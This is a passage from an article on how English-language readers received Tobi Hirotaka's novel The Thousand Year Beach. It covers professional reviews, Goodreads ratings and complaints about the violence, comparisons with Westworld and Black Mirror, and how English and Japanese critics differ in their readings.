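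### Reviews of the English edition

In the press release, Nick Mamatas, the editor at Haikasoru, describes Tobi as "renowned among SF fans and critics". The prizes support this claim for Japan, but few English-language readers can have known the name, because only two of Tobi's stories had appeared in English, in anthologies from 2012 and 2016.

Nicoll posted his review on 9 May 2018, about six weeks before publication. He introduces the Realm as a "pleasing simulation of perfect summer" and an idealised version of a place that would surely disappoint in real life. He says tourists would spoil it, and their absence has kept it perfect. He then turns to the plot with "All things end." This opening presents the novel as the story of a paradise about to be lost. It gives newcomers much the same first impression as the novel, which shows the town's charm before revealing its purpose.

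SF in Translation, by contrast, discloses the whole plot. The review calls the book an "sf-horror novel", names memory, love, fear and abuse as its major themes, and warns that the battles with the Spiders are hard to read. The reviewer finds the story disturbing and at times horrifying, but praises Treyvaud's translation as skilful and welcomes the novel as "a fascinating addition" to the Japanese speculative fiction available in English.

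Lenni, who received a free copy in exchange for an honest review, highly recommended the book and reported having "so much fun" with it. Lenni compared it to *Wreck-It Ralph*, Disney's film about arcade game characters, with the ending rewritten by the makers of *Black Mirror*, the British television series about technology going wrong, and described it as a book for mature readers.

Ordinary readers were more divided. On Goodreads, the novel averages about 3.2 out of five from 110 ratings. Forty-eight readers gave it four or five stars, twenty-nine gave it one or two, and no single score received even a third of the ratings. The site pools all editions, but almost all of the 22 written reviews are in English, so the ratings are a poor guide to opinion in Japan. There are also too few ratings to support firm conclusions.

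Many of the complaints concern the violence. Hannah wanted to know why anyone was torturing the AIs after so long, but did not want to read "chapter after chapter of torture" to find out. A reader signing as S. called the book "brutal torture porn" in 2024 and found its sexual content unnecessary. A sharper criticism came from an unnamed reviewer in 2019, who accepted that the dark turn might be logical but thought the novel seemed to revel in it.

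Others objected to the construction. In 2019, Shabbeer Hassan thought the novel had a number of great ideas but a flimsy plot. James called it the worst thing he had read in quite some time and found Langoni's reasons for the killing extremely poorly explained, although he considered the translation excellent. Three reviewers gave up before the end, two of them almost at once. One of those two found the writing dry, while others found the book too lurid. That reviewer probably stopped before reaching the horror, which comes after a slow opening.

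Several readers admired the book without being sure they liked it. In 2025, Chris Duval called it "engrossing and very imaginative" and compared it to Latin American magic realism, with that genre's vulgarity and grotesque transformations moved into a virtual world. Arielle, also writing in 2025, finished it in a day and was glad to have read it, but could not claim to have enjoyed it and felt ill at some of the descriptions. She likened it to *Evangelion* with more focus on pain and memory. A reviewer writing in Chinese in 2024 said it felt like watching Japanese anime, and found the ideas not especially new but thought Tobi's handling kept them from being dull.

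The sixteen-year delay may have made the novel seem less original. English-language reviewers compared it to *Westworld*, in which visitors to a theme park mistreat its lifelike robots, and to "San Junipero", a 2016 episode of *Black Mirror* set in a simulated seaside town. Ian Casey pointed out that Tobi's book came before the episode. *Westworld* began as a film in 1973, so the idea of guests abusing artificial hosts was already old in 2002, but the television remake had made it very familiar by 2018. Readers who already expect the guests to be cruel miss one of the book's main surprises; Hannah, for example, wrote that "obviously" the guests were going to abuse the AIs.

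### Where the readings differ

English reviewers and Japanese critics agree that abuse is central to the novel, but they disagree about who is being criticized. SF in Translation takes the "exploitative entertainment" that Tobi mentioned to Semel to be the resort. Nakamata includes the reader in the criticism. On Nakamata's reading, the novel both depicts exploitation and is an example of it.

The Goodreads reviews count against Nakamata's version, in which the reader grows hungry for more cruelty. Hannah kept reading despite the cruelty because she wanted an explanation. Nicholas Ackerman found the scenes of past abuse repulsive and "easily skimmable", which suggests he didn't want more of them. Nakamata could answer that disgusted readers still kept reading, and Arielle finished the book in a day. But curiosity about the plot is a different motive from pleasure in pain, which was the only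 motive the guests of the Costa del Número had.

Part of the contrast arises because critics writing essays look for a theory of the book, while people posting on Goodreads mostly want to tell others whether to read it. Japan surely also has readers who disliked the novel for the same reasons as James and Hannah, but a paperback afterword is very unlikely to include their views.

English readers have had to judge the first book alone because its sequel, *Ragged Girl*, has no English edition. Several of their complaints are about things the sequel explains, such as how the Glass Eyes can alter the world and what made Langoni as he is. These are still valid criticisms of *The Thousand Year Beach*, since a novel ought to make sense without its sequel, but Haikasoru did present the book as the first in a series. Scotty Marinara, who enjoyed it in 2019 despite being uneasy about it, promised to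 read the sequel.
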